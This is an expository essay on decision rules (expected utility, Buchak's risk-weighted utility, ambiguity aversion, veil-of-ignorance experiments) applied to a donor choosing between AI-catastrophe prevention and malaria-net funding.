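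Chung tries to avoid the argument about decision rules by modelling an economy. He finds that when people differ enough in how productive they are, utilitarian institutions leave every member of society better off than Rawls's principles do. The parties could then choose utilitarianism without assigning probabilities, since they would be better off under it whoever they turned out to be. His result concerns the institutions of a productive economy and doesn't apply to the grant, where each act is better in some states and worse in others.

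### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about what rational people would choose, and experimenters have studied what people actually choose. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups discuss principles for distributing income before the members learned what their own incomes would be. The groups tended to favour maximising average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, a compromise that matches neither Rawls's principle nor Harsanyi's.

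*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) supports Harsanyi's side with seven experiments involving more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered a dilemma as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected, then answered the ordinary version. A control group answered only the ordinary version. In one dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Those who had first reasoned behind the veil were more willing to sacrifice one person for several. They also made more utilitarian choices about a medical dilemma, self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues ruled out anchoring on the first answer as an explanation, and showed that thinking about probabilities or other people's perspectives was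 not enough to produce the effect.

In two follow-up studies, reported in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 and then 1,276 people which COVID-19 patients should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants generally opposed giving priority to the young, but reversed their view when they had to imagine not knowing their own age. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their findings as support for consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results.

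Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), a team largely from the AI company DeepMind, got results closer to what Rawls expected. For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, they recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for money, some in much richer fields than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible or help the players who started with the least. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

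In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to have the assistant help the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of the control group in the first study, which had a small sample, and 2.6 and 2.2 times in the two largest. There was no clear effect in the study that replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". People behind the veil also tended to keep their choice. In the second study, participants later received a new position in which helping the worst-off would cost them money. Of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off, 66% kept to that choice, compared with 30% of the control group.

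These participants don't seem to have been protecting themselves against bad luck, as a maximin chooser would. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. However, the effect also appeared when participants knew the other players were bots, a result Weidinger and colleagues call surprising, and it is hard to see what fairness to a bot would involve.

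The experiments differ in what people could choose. In the footbridge dilemma, somebody dies whichever option you take, so the worst place is equally bad under both and maximin ranks them equally. A participant who wants to save five is therefore rejecting a rule against using one person to help others, but not maximin. Weidinger's participants chose between helping the worst-off player and maximising the total, but could not choose a guaranteed floor with maximisation above it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered that option, and it was popular. So the evidence doesn't show that people behind a veil are naturally utilitarian or Rawlsian. None of these studies covered extinction, where there may be no floor to guarantee.

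### Expected utility in the grant example

Without a veil, the donor can apply expected utility directly to the three states in the grant example. For A, work against an AI catastrophe, and P, poverty relief, the sums are:

EU(A) = 0.90 × 100 + 0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92

EU(P) = 0.90 × 101 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 = 91

A wins by one unit, the reverse of maximin's verdict. To see what drives this, keep V for the value of escaping catastrophe and b for the benefit of the aid. Let s be the chance that there is no catastrophe either way, and q the chance that the grant to A averts one. A is worth (s + q)V and P is worth sV + b. Taking sV from both, we find that A is better when

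q × V > b

The grant has the higher expected utility if the probability that it averts the catastrophe, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the good that the aid would do. In the example, 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is more than 1. If the grant cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the product would be 0.5 and P would have the higher expected utility.

The residual risk no longer appears in the formula. A was rejected under maximin because it fails in state 3, but under expected utility the donor considers only how much of the risk her grant removes. She can also include the chance, h, that safety research causes a catastrophe, which changes the condition to (q − h)V > b. If h is 1%, taken from the probability of state 1, the two acts tie at 91. The possibility that safety research backfires therefore defeats A only if the donor thinks it is fairly likely.

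### The case from people now alive

Under this formula, the argument is about how large q and V are. Suppose first that only people alive today count, and that they all count equally. The $5.5 million that would save about 1,000 lives through bed nets would then do more good if spent on AI safety, provided it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in eight million.

That is a far smaller change than the two percentage points in the example. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that present lives alone justify much more spending on prevention. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An American's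 chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the US government, including AI safety research, better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, and arms control. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation of the benefit runs as follows:

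- Given a world population below nine billion, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. A cut of 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
- US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At the Transportation Department's lowest figure, $7 million per life saved, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
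- About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, whose share is $517 billion.

So the package is worth its price to living Americans, even if we ignore the benefits to foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. Much depends on these estimates of risk reduction, which are judgements. To defend the lower one, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

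Their argument is about what governments should pay, and a donor faces a stricter test. If she counts everyone in the world equally, spending $400 billion to cut the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than $7 million, but about fifteen times GiveWell's $5,500. Even a cut of 0.5 percentage points would cost $16,000 per life, which is still more than GiveWell's figure. Mosquito nets could not absorb $400 billion at the current price per life saved, but a single donor would spend far less than that.

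The comparison could still favour AI safety, because some parts of the package are much cheaper. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The same money spent on nets would save about 1.8 million people, at $5,500 per life. To match that, the AI work would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe on their scale by about 0.04 percentage points. That may seem plausible to someone who thinks the risk from AI is 10% this century, but not to someone who doubts that current safety research would work on more advanced systems. If we count only present lives, expected utility gives a good reason to take AI safety seriously but doesn't settle the choice between the two causes.

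### People who might never exist

Many people who work on existential risk would say this leaves out most of what is at stake, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. But Harsanyi's argument takes the n people as given, so if they are the people now alive, his observer cares about extinction only because it would kill them. To include people who might never be born, we have to decide whether the observer could turn out to be one of them.

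Suppose everyone alive becomes infertile but otherwise lives a normal life. There are eight billion people, with an average utility of 50. If humanity had continued, another 80 billion people would have lived good lives, with a slightly lower average utility of 45. For simplicity, the example excludes everyone who has already died. The observer's expected utility depends on who he thinks he might be.

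| The observer might be | Humanity ends | Humanity continues |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 8 billion people alive now | 50 | 50 |
| Anyone who ever lives, with existence guaranteed | 50 | 45.5 |
| Any of the 88 billion possible people, who may never exist | 4.5 | 45.5 |

In the first row, the observer has no preference. In the second, he maximises average utility and prefers extinction, because people's lives would go slightly less well on average in the longer future. He would change his mind if the later lives averaged 55. If we included people who have already died, his verdict would also depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant to whether humanity should continue.

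In the third row, never existing counts as zero. The observer divides by 88 billion in both columns, so he ranks the outcomes by total utility and strongly prefers survival. This is the version that gives future lives so much weight. It requires us to treat nonexistence as something that can happen to a person, with a value we can compare to that of being alive. It also ranks a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose members all flourish.

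When two options have the same number of people, average and total utility rank them the same way, so Harsanyi did not have to choose between the two measures when comparing capitalism with socialism. We do have to choose when extinction is possible, because it changes how many people will exist, and the assumptions of equal chances and expected utility don't determine which measure to use.

### How much the future adds

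If the donor opts for total utility, the stakes can become enormous. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* includes a scenario in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which amounts to 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by one-millionth of one percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed this kind of argument would have to impose extreme burdens on people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

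Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts total utility for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. He first distinguishes the risk in one century from the cumulative risk over all of them. Humanity can enjoy Bostrom's billion years only by surviving ten million centuries in a row. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of that requires a risk of about two in a million per century. Many researchers who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. This seemingly tiny improvement therefore requires making every century about a hundred thousand times safer, and people today can do little about the risks in the year 500,000.

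Thorstad's correction for background risk follows from this. If humanity avoids one catastrophe but faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to last only about four more centuries. At 1%, it can expect to last about a hundred. With 10 billion people per century, that is about 40 billion expected future lives in the first case and a trillion in the second. So the more dangerous we think the future is, the less we should expect to gain by surviving the present danger. People usually argue the opposite when they make the case for work on existential risk.

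He applies this to a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on cutting the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. Using one of their methods for estimating that risk, they calculated a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. But with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of biological risk and a total risk of only 1% per century, the proposal costs $50 or less per year of life, which is less than the charities.

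Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population. Estimates like Bostrom's assume there will be about as many people as the Earth can support, but women now have 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965 and still falling. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Their calculation projects a trend far into the future, and fertility could recover. But Thorstad finds that population matters even if humans settle other stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, spending on extinction risk beats spending on global health as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. When Thorstad gives settlers a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.145%.

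This assumes that danger continues at roughly its present level. If humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there, surviving it is worth vastly more. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside. Whether risk will fall this way matters a great deal for AI, because some people expect a well-aligned system to help remove the other risks, while others expect each powerful new technology to bring its own dangers.

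These estimates change how much the $5.5 million grant must reduce the chance of extinction to do as much good as the nets. If the donor counts only people now alive, the grant must reduce it by one in eight million. If she adds 40 billion future lives, as in Thorstad's case of 20% risk per century, the required reduction is one in 48 million. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, it is one in ten trillion, and almost any serious safety project would meet that threshold if it was more likely to help than to harm.

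## Giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring probability

Many people want a rule between expected utility and maximin. They would give up more to avoid a catastrophe than expected utility justifies, but they would still fly to Chicago for a good job despite the small risk of a crash. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed such a rule.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes someone choosing between law school and music school. Law school has a 99% chance of leading to a successful career with a utility of 1. Music school has only a 10% chance, but success there has a utility of 10. Failure is worth 0 either way. Expected utility is 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music wins narrowly. Buchak thinks a person who accepts these numbers could still reasonably choose law. That person has only one life, and may care more about keeping it from going badly than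 about the chance that it goes brilliantly. Utilities and probabilities alone don't determine how to trade these off, so Buchak adds a third element, the *risk function*.

### The risk function

To calculate an act's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), list its outcomes from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst one, because the chooser gets at least that whatever happens. Then add each improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

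REU = u1 + r(p2) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2) + …

Here u1 is the lowest utility, u2 is the next lowest, and p2 is the probability of getting at least u2. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of 1%. Buchak describes someone with weights like these as risk-avoidant. With r(p) = p², law school scores 0.98 and music school scores 0.1.

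Economists usually say people are cautious about risking money because each extra dollar is worth less to them as they get richer. Utilities already reflect this. Buchak's chooser can also be cautious about utility itself. Only this second kind of caution can affect the grant example, because the table contains only utilities.

With r(p) = p², the two grants score as follows:

REU(A) = 0 + 0.92² × 100 = 84.64

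REU(P) = 1 + 0.90² × 100 = 82

A grant to A, the work against an AI catastrophe, raises the chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.92. That gain is worth 2 units under expected utility and 3.64 units when the probabilities are squared. The good from poverty relief is certain, so it counts as 1 unit either way. A's lead over poverty relief therefore grows from 1 unit to 2.64.

In the notation of the previous section, A now wins if

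[r(s + q) − r(s)] × V > b

For a realistic grant, q is tiny, and the left side is roughly q × V multiplied by the slope of r at s. With r(p) = p² and a 90% chance of survival, the slope is 1.8. If only present lives count, the $5.5 million grant had to cut the chance of extinction by one in eight million to match the nets. A risk-avoidant donor with this function would need a cut of only about one in 14 million. This difference is small compared with the disagreements about q and V, which span many orders of magnitude.

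The slope is 2s, so it also depends on how safe the world already is. If someone thinks extinction has a 50% chance, the slope is 1 and risk avoidance adds nothing to the case for prevention. If she thinks extinction is more likely than that, risk avoidance weakens the case, because survival would be a lucky result and a risk-avoidant person gives less weight to lucky results.

### How much caution it takes to reach maximin

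We can make the donor more cautious by using r(p) = p^k and raising k.

| k | A: work against AI catastrophe | P: poverty relief | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 92 | 91 | A |
| 2 | 84.64 | 82 | A |
| 5 | 65.91 | 60.05 | A |
| 11 | 39.96 | 32.38 | A |
| 50 | 1.547 | 1.515 | A |
| 51 | 1.423 | 1.464 | P |

A's lead grows until k is about 11, then shrinks, and P overtakes A when k is between 50 and 51. As k rises without limit, the weight on every uncertain improvement falls to zero, so only the worst outcome counts. Maximin is therefore the limit of risk avoidance, but in the grant example it favors P, while every moderate degree of risk avoidance favors A. A donor who feels that catastrophes deserve extra weight should not assume that maximin is a stricter version of her own view.

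Hardly anyone could want a k of 50, which gives the better half of the possibilities less than a quadrillionth of the total weight. Buchak speculates that a reasonable person could care about the worse half up to about five times as much as the better half, which corresponds to a k of about 2.5. At that k, A scores higher, with 81.18 against 77.84. She rules out maximin because it gives no credit to what she calls venturesomeness, the virtue of leaving some chance that things go very well. In a lecture published by the Global Priorities Institute (2019), she explains that, like Harsanyi, she thinks it unreasonable never to cross a street. Jumping out of an aeroplane with a homemade parachute is also a mistake, because it gives too little weight to the worst outcome.

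### Taking risks for other people

The donor is gambling with other people's lives, and they may not share her attitude to risk. Buchak proposes that when we choose for people whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Suppose you drive a carpool and discover that the back seatbelts are broken. You would need your passengers' permission to drive them with the belts broken, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turned out that they would all have preferred to take the risk.

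She applies the principle to climate policy, where most of those affected are not yet born. In her illustration, unrestricted industry brings a 5% chance of extreme warming. The utility for future people is −10,000 if that warming happens and 500 if it doesn't. Limits on emissions cut the chance to 1% but reduce the utility without extreme warming to 0. Industry has the higher expected utility, at −25 against −100. With k at 2.5, the limits score higher, at about −248 against −764.

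Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to the claim that respect for future people requires this much caution. Buchak's principle is harder to apply to extinction than to seatbelts. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people to complain that we took too many risks on their behalf, and if it survives, the people who exist will owe their lives to that survival. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used the principle to argue against preventing extinction, because survival also carries terrible risks.

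### Nets, insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak's lecture asked whether effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited resources, should focus on global health or existential threats. Her answer compares three kinds of programme:

- A steady programme, such as distributing mosquito nets, is almost certain to do a small amount of good.
- "Existential insurance" lowers the probability of something terrible, such as nuclear war.
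- An "existential lottery ticket" raises the probability of something wonderful, such as settling other planets.

She gives the terrible event a utility of −100, the wonderful one 100 and anything else 0. The insurance lowers the chance of the terrible event by one percentage point, the lottery ticket raises the chance of the wonderful one by the same amount, and the steady programme adds just over 1 unit of utility if neither happens. All three therefore raise expected utility by 1. Suppose each extreme starts with a 5% chance and r(p) = p². The insurance then adds 1.91 units of risk-weighted utility, the steady programme 1 and the lottery ticket 0.11.

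A risk-avoidant donor therefore ranks insurance first, nets second and the lottery ticket last, while a risk-seeking donor ranks them in the opposite order. This is a problem for anyone who funds nets because nets feel safe, since a dislike of risk to the world is a reason to buy the insurance instead. But Buchak assumes that the programmes are equally good on average, which many donors dispute. She also notes that treating a catastrophe as far worse than a world with today's poverty and disease depends on a particular way of adding up good and bad lives.

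Risk avoidance can also be a reason to split money between charities. If two equally good charities succeed in opposite circumstances, giving to both guarantees a middling result, which a risk-avoidant donor prefers to an all-or-nothing one. This reason no longer applies when one of the charities already insures against a risk to the world. In the grant example with r(p) = p², if half the money did half as much good, an even split would score 83.31, while giving everything to A would score 84.64.

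The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill say that being risk-averse about total welfare seems to strengthen the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should usually decide where our resources go. Their reason is that the far-future work they discuss is mostly meant to prevent catastrophes. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), written with two co-authors, they say more cautiously that this kind of risk aversion can either strengthen or weaken the case.

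### Caution about the difference one makes

Many donors who cite risk as a reason to prefer nets seem to have another kind of risk in mind, the risk of wasting their money. To model this, we compare each grant with what would happen if the donor gave nothing.

| State | Probability | World without the grant | A adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No catastrophe either way | 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
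| 2. Catastrophe unless the grant funds A | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 3. Catastrophe either way | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In expectation A adds 2 and P adds 1, so an expected utility maximiser still prefers A. With r(p) = p², A's 100 units get a weight of 0.02², or 0.0004, which makes them worth 0.04. P is then better because it adds 1 for certain. Very little caution is needed for this result, since P is better once k is above about 1.18. When the same donor was cautious about the state of the world, k had to be above 50.

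In a paper with Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, Greaves and MacAskill argue that caution of this kind conflicts with benevolence. A benevolent person wants the world to be better, while someone who wants to make a difference wants to be the one who improves it, and these wishes can conflict. They imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon only wants to make the biggest difference, he should hope for the severe landslide. Greaves and colleagues accept that this need not affect what he does, since he should help in either case. They think caution about the difference one makes is worse, because it leads people to choose worse acts.

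They show this with a coin toss. If you do nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. You can add 10 whichever way the coin lands, so that the world ends up at 20 or 10. Or you can add nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so that it ends up at 10 or 25. The first option gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and the second gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. The second is clearly better. Decision theorists say that it *stochastically dominates* the first, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But with r(p) = p² applied to the difference you make, the first option is worth 10 and the second only 6.25.

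This is a strong objection to the attitude, but it doesn't prove that choosing P in the grant example is a mistake. Neither grant stochastically dominates the other, because P gives a better chance of reaching a value of 1 and A gives a better chance of reaching 100. A donor could choose P for a reason unrelated to her own role, such as compassion or justice.

Their other argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to half a life, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. The two risky projects depend on opposite conditions, so exactly one will succeed. If each man again uses p², he values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1. Both therefore choose the safe project and together do three lives' worth of good, although the two risky projects would have saved four lives for certain.

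Purely benevolent people can also get bad results together, for instance when two friends trying to meet for lunch guess wrongly where the other is going. Greaves and colleagues answer that the friends fail because of their false beliefs about each other, whereas Rio and Renzo fail because of what they want. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because two benevolent people can end up in the same trap if one is more risk-averse than the other about how well the world goes. One solution they consider is that benevolence requires a particular degree of risk aversion. Buchak could hardly accept that, because she thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable.

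Rio and Renzo could also escape by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues wonder why they should stop at two people instead of including everyone, which would bring them close to caring about the world itself. Pooling helps Rio and Renzo because their risks cancel out, but the risks of AI safety projects may not. Suppose five donors fund five projects, each averting the catastrophe in a different 2% of cases. Together they have a 10% chance of adding 100 units, which is worth 1 under p², while five aid grants add 5 for certain. The group still chooses aid, because all five projects achieve nothing if no catastrophe was coming.

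A donor might reply that she wants her life to mean something, and that a life spent on research that turned out to be unnecessary would mean less than one that saved hundreds of children. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent, because if she hopes to find meaning through benevolence, she won't get it from a preference that works against benevolence. That seems right about donors who see themselves as trying to do the most good, but it has less force against those who openly want to be the person who helped. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that this wish is always wrong.

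### Rethink Priorities' comparison of causes

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) tested both kinds of caution on estimates for real causes, comparing work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Duffy modelled two sorts of existential-risk project. The riskier one does more good on average, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She also varied how long the benefits of averting a catastrophe last, from 100–1,000 years to 10,000–100,000 years.

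Duffy modelled caution about the world by using Buchak's formula with eight possible states, which combine the loss or survival of humanity's future with whether hens and shrimp are sentient and suffering. She modelled caution about the difference made by applying similar weights to each project's own effects. She also tested ambiguity aversion, which here means giving extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates.

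The scores below are powers of ten per $1,000 spent, at moderate levels of risk aversion. A score of 3 means a project does at least 1,000 units of good, and −5 means it does more than 100,000 units of harm after weighting. The units differ between columns, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Cautious about the world | Cautious about the world, strongly ambiguity-averse | Cautious about the difference made |
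|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential-risk project, long benefits | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Safer existential-risk project, long benefits | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Safer existential-risk project, shorter benefits | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Caution about the world leaves the long-benefit projects far ahead of mosquito nets, although it doesn't widen their lead as it did in the grant example. Caution about the difference made makes them worse than doing nothing, because they might backfire. Suppose you would choose a gamble on saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success. Rethink Priorities finds that someone with this attitude should fund none of the existential-risk projects in the model. If r has the form p^k, this attitude corresponds to a k of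 only about 1.3.

The inputs deserve less trust than the pattern. Duffy says that many of them are guesses, the model of existential risk is simplified, and she ignored diminishing returns. The existential-risk projects are also hypothetical, so the scores don't describe any actual AI safety group. The scores depend heavily on the risk that a project backfires. Under strong ambiguity aversion, the safer project stays well above zero while the riskier one falls far below it, so a donor with this aversion needs to know which safety project she is funding before she can compare it with nets.

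### Risk avoidance or ambiguity aversion

Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* applies her rule to the original position. It argues that if people there are risk-avoidant, everyone's interests matter but those of the worse off matter more. This puts her between Harsanyi and Rawls. Take the two societies of three people from the previous section, with utilities of (10, 50, 60) and (20, 25, 30). With r(p) = p², the first scores 28.9 and the second 22.8, so she would choose the first, as Harsanyi would. The second, which maximin favours, scores higher only when the exponent k is above about 3.1.

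In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak asks what could justify special attention to the worst case, whether in Rawls's difference principle or in precautionary rules for the environment. One possible basis is ambiguity aversion. If we can't give the possibilities precise probabilities, we should decide as if the unfavourable ones were true. The other is risk avoidance, on which worse possibilities deserve more weight even when we know their exact probabilities. Either can support a moderate view that still gives some weight to the better cases. She argues that risk avoidance is the better basis because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold these principles.

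If every AI researcher agreed, on good evidence, that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, a donor who had been cautious only because the figure was in doubt would no longer have a reason to give the catastrophe extra weight. A risk-avoidant donor would still have one, because eight billion deaths would be just as bad whether or not the probability was known.

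## Unknown probabilities: ambiguity aversion and minimax regret

Decision theorists call a situation *ambiguous* when the evidence supports only a range or set of probabilities. Most donors face ambiguity about AI risk because researchers' estimates of it differ so widely. Many people become more cautious when they don't know the odds, and the classic evidence for this comes from bets on coloured balls.

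### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms for expected utility nor wish to. The economics teaching site EconPort describes a version with one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and you win $100 if you bet on the right colour. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

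Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Both bets have known odds, one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow". But no probability for black fits both choices. Choosing red over black suggests that they think black has less than a one-in-three chance. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" suggests that they think it has more, because yellow wins either way and the bets differ only in black and red.

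The choices conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball loses both of the first two bets and wins both of the second two, so people who prefer red in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second. Savage thought of his axioms as maxims that a person would want to follow on reflection, and didn't claim that everyone obeys them. Ellsberg's examples are awkward for him because the people who break the principle do so deliberately and in a way that a simple rule can describe.

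### Going by the lowest expected utility

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided a theory of such choices in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The chooser starts with a set C of probability distributions that her evidence doesn't rule out. She calculates the expected utility of each act under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure:

M(a) = the minimum of EU(a, p) over all distributions p in C

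She then picks the act with the highest M(a). In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Someone who follows the rule therefore chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", a combination that Savage's axioms forbid.

The rule is the same as maximizing expected utility if C contains only one distribution. It becomes outcome maximin if C contains every possible distribution, because for each act some distribution makes its worst state certain. The rule's caution therefore depends on how many distributions the chooser excludes.

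A less pessimistic version, α-maximin, also takes account of the highest expected utility:

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

With α at 1, this is maxmin expected utility. At 0.5, the chooser is neutral about ambiguity, and values in between represent milder aversion to it. (Some writers attach α to the highest value instead, so the same number can mean opposite attitudes.)

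### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the work

In the grant example, A (the AI work) removes a fifth of the 10% risk that remains under P (poverty relief). Let R be the risk and f the fraction that A removes. Then:

EU(A) = 100 × (1 − R + f × R)

EU(P) = 100 × (1 − R) + 1

Two donors might be unsure about different things. The first is confident that the work removes a fifth of the risk, but thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The second accepts that the risk is 10%, but thinks the work could remove between none and 40% of it.

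| What the donor doubts | A, lowest | A, highest | P, lowest | P, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk (1% to 20%) | 84 | 99.2 | 81 | 100 |
| Effect of the work (none to 40%) | 90 | 94 | 91 | 91 |

Under maxmin expected utility, the first donor chooses A, by 84 to 81, because in the worst case the danger is large and removing a fifth of it is worth a lot. The second chooses P, by 91 to 90, because in the worst case money spent on prevention achieves nothing. So doubt about the size of the danger favours prevention, while doubt about the effectiveness of prevention favours aid.

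The second result holds only if the donor is quite pessimistic. With α-maximin, the second donor switches to P only when α is above 0.75, while the first chooses A for any α above about 0.21. A donor who only leans towards caution would therefore fund A in both cases.

Real donors usually have both doubts. Suppose the risk is between 1% and 20% and the work removes between none of it and 40%. The lowest values are then 80 for A and 81 for P, so P wins. In general, A wins under maxmin expected utility if

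(lowest f) × (highest R) × V > b

where V is the value of escaping catastrophe and b is the good that the aid does. If the lowest f is zero, no value of V is large enough. A lost under outcome maximin for the same reason. If the donor can rule out complete failure, though, the requirement may be modest. Counting only people now alive, and with a highest risk of 20%, a $5.5 million grant has to be sure of removing at least one part in 1.6 million of the risk to match the nets.

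She could also fund rival projects. Suppose two research programmes rest on opposite theories about how dangerous AI systems will behave. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows how likely each is to be right. Each programme removes 40% of the risk if its theory is right and none otherwise. Funding either one alone has a lowest expected utility of 90, below P's 91. If half the money does half as much, splitting the grant between them removes 20% of the risk whichever theory is right, for an expected utility of 92. Splitting doesn't help a donor who suspects that no approach will work.

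### Where the range comes from

The first donor chooses A because her range goes up to 20%. If it stopped at 5%, the two acts would tie at 96, and below that P would win. If she used the middle 90% of answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which ran from 0% to 70%, A would win by 44 to 31. So her choice depends only on the highest estimate she takes seriously.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object to the rule for this reason. They borrow the image of a committee in which each probability distribution that fits the evidence has a vote. Maxmin expected utility counts only the vote of the most pessimistic member, and α-maximin counts only the votes of the most pessimistic and the most optimistic. If two policies did equally well at these extremes, neither rule would favor the one that did much better in between.

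Other rules don't rely on the extremes but are too permissive to help the donors choose. One such rule allows any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one of the distributions. For the first donor, P is best if the risk is below 5% and A is best if it is above 5%, so she may do either. The second donor may also do either, because A is best only if the work removes more than a tenth of the risk.

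Savage would have advised both donors to weight each candidate probability by how likely they think it is to be right, then average them into a single figure, which removes the ambiguity. If the first donor gives equal weight to every risk from 1% to 20%, she gets 10.5%, and A wins by 91.6 to 90.5. The second gets an average effect of 20%, as in the original example, and A wins by 92 to 91. The philosopher James Joyce and others reply that when evidence is incomplete, even a perfectly rational person should have an imprecise opinion. On this view, none of the probabilities in the range is the correct one, so there is nothing to average over. This is a reasonable account of imprecise belief, but it doesn't explain why somebody with such a belief should decide by the worst end of the range.

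### Ambiguity about the difference one makes

The table above measures how good the world will be. Many donors instead want to be confident about what their own money achieves, and this would change the first donor's choice. Compared with giving nothing, A adds between 0.2 units, if the risk is 1%, and 4 units, if it is 20%. P always adds 1 unit. She now chooses P, because its minimum of 1 unit is higher than A's minimum of 0.2. The second donor also chooses P, because A might add nothing.

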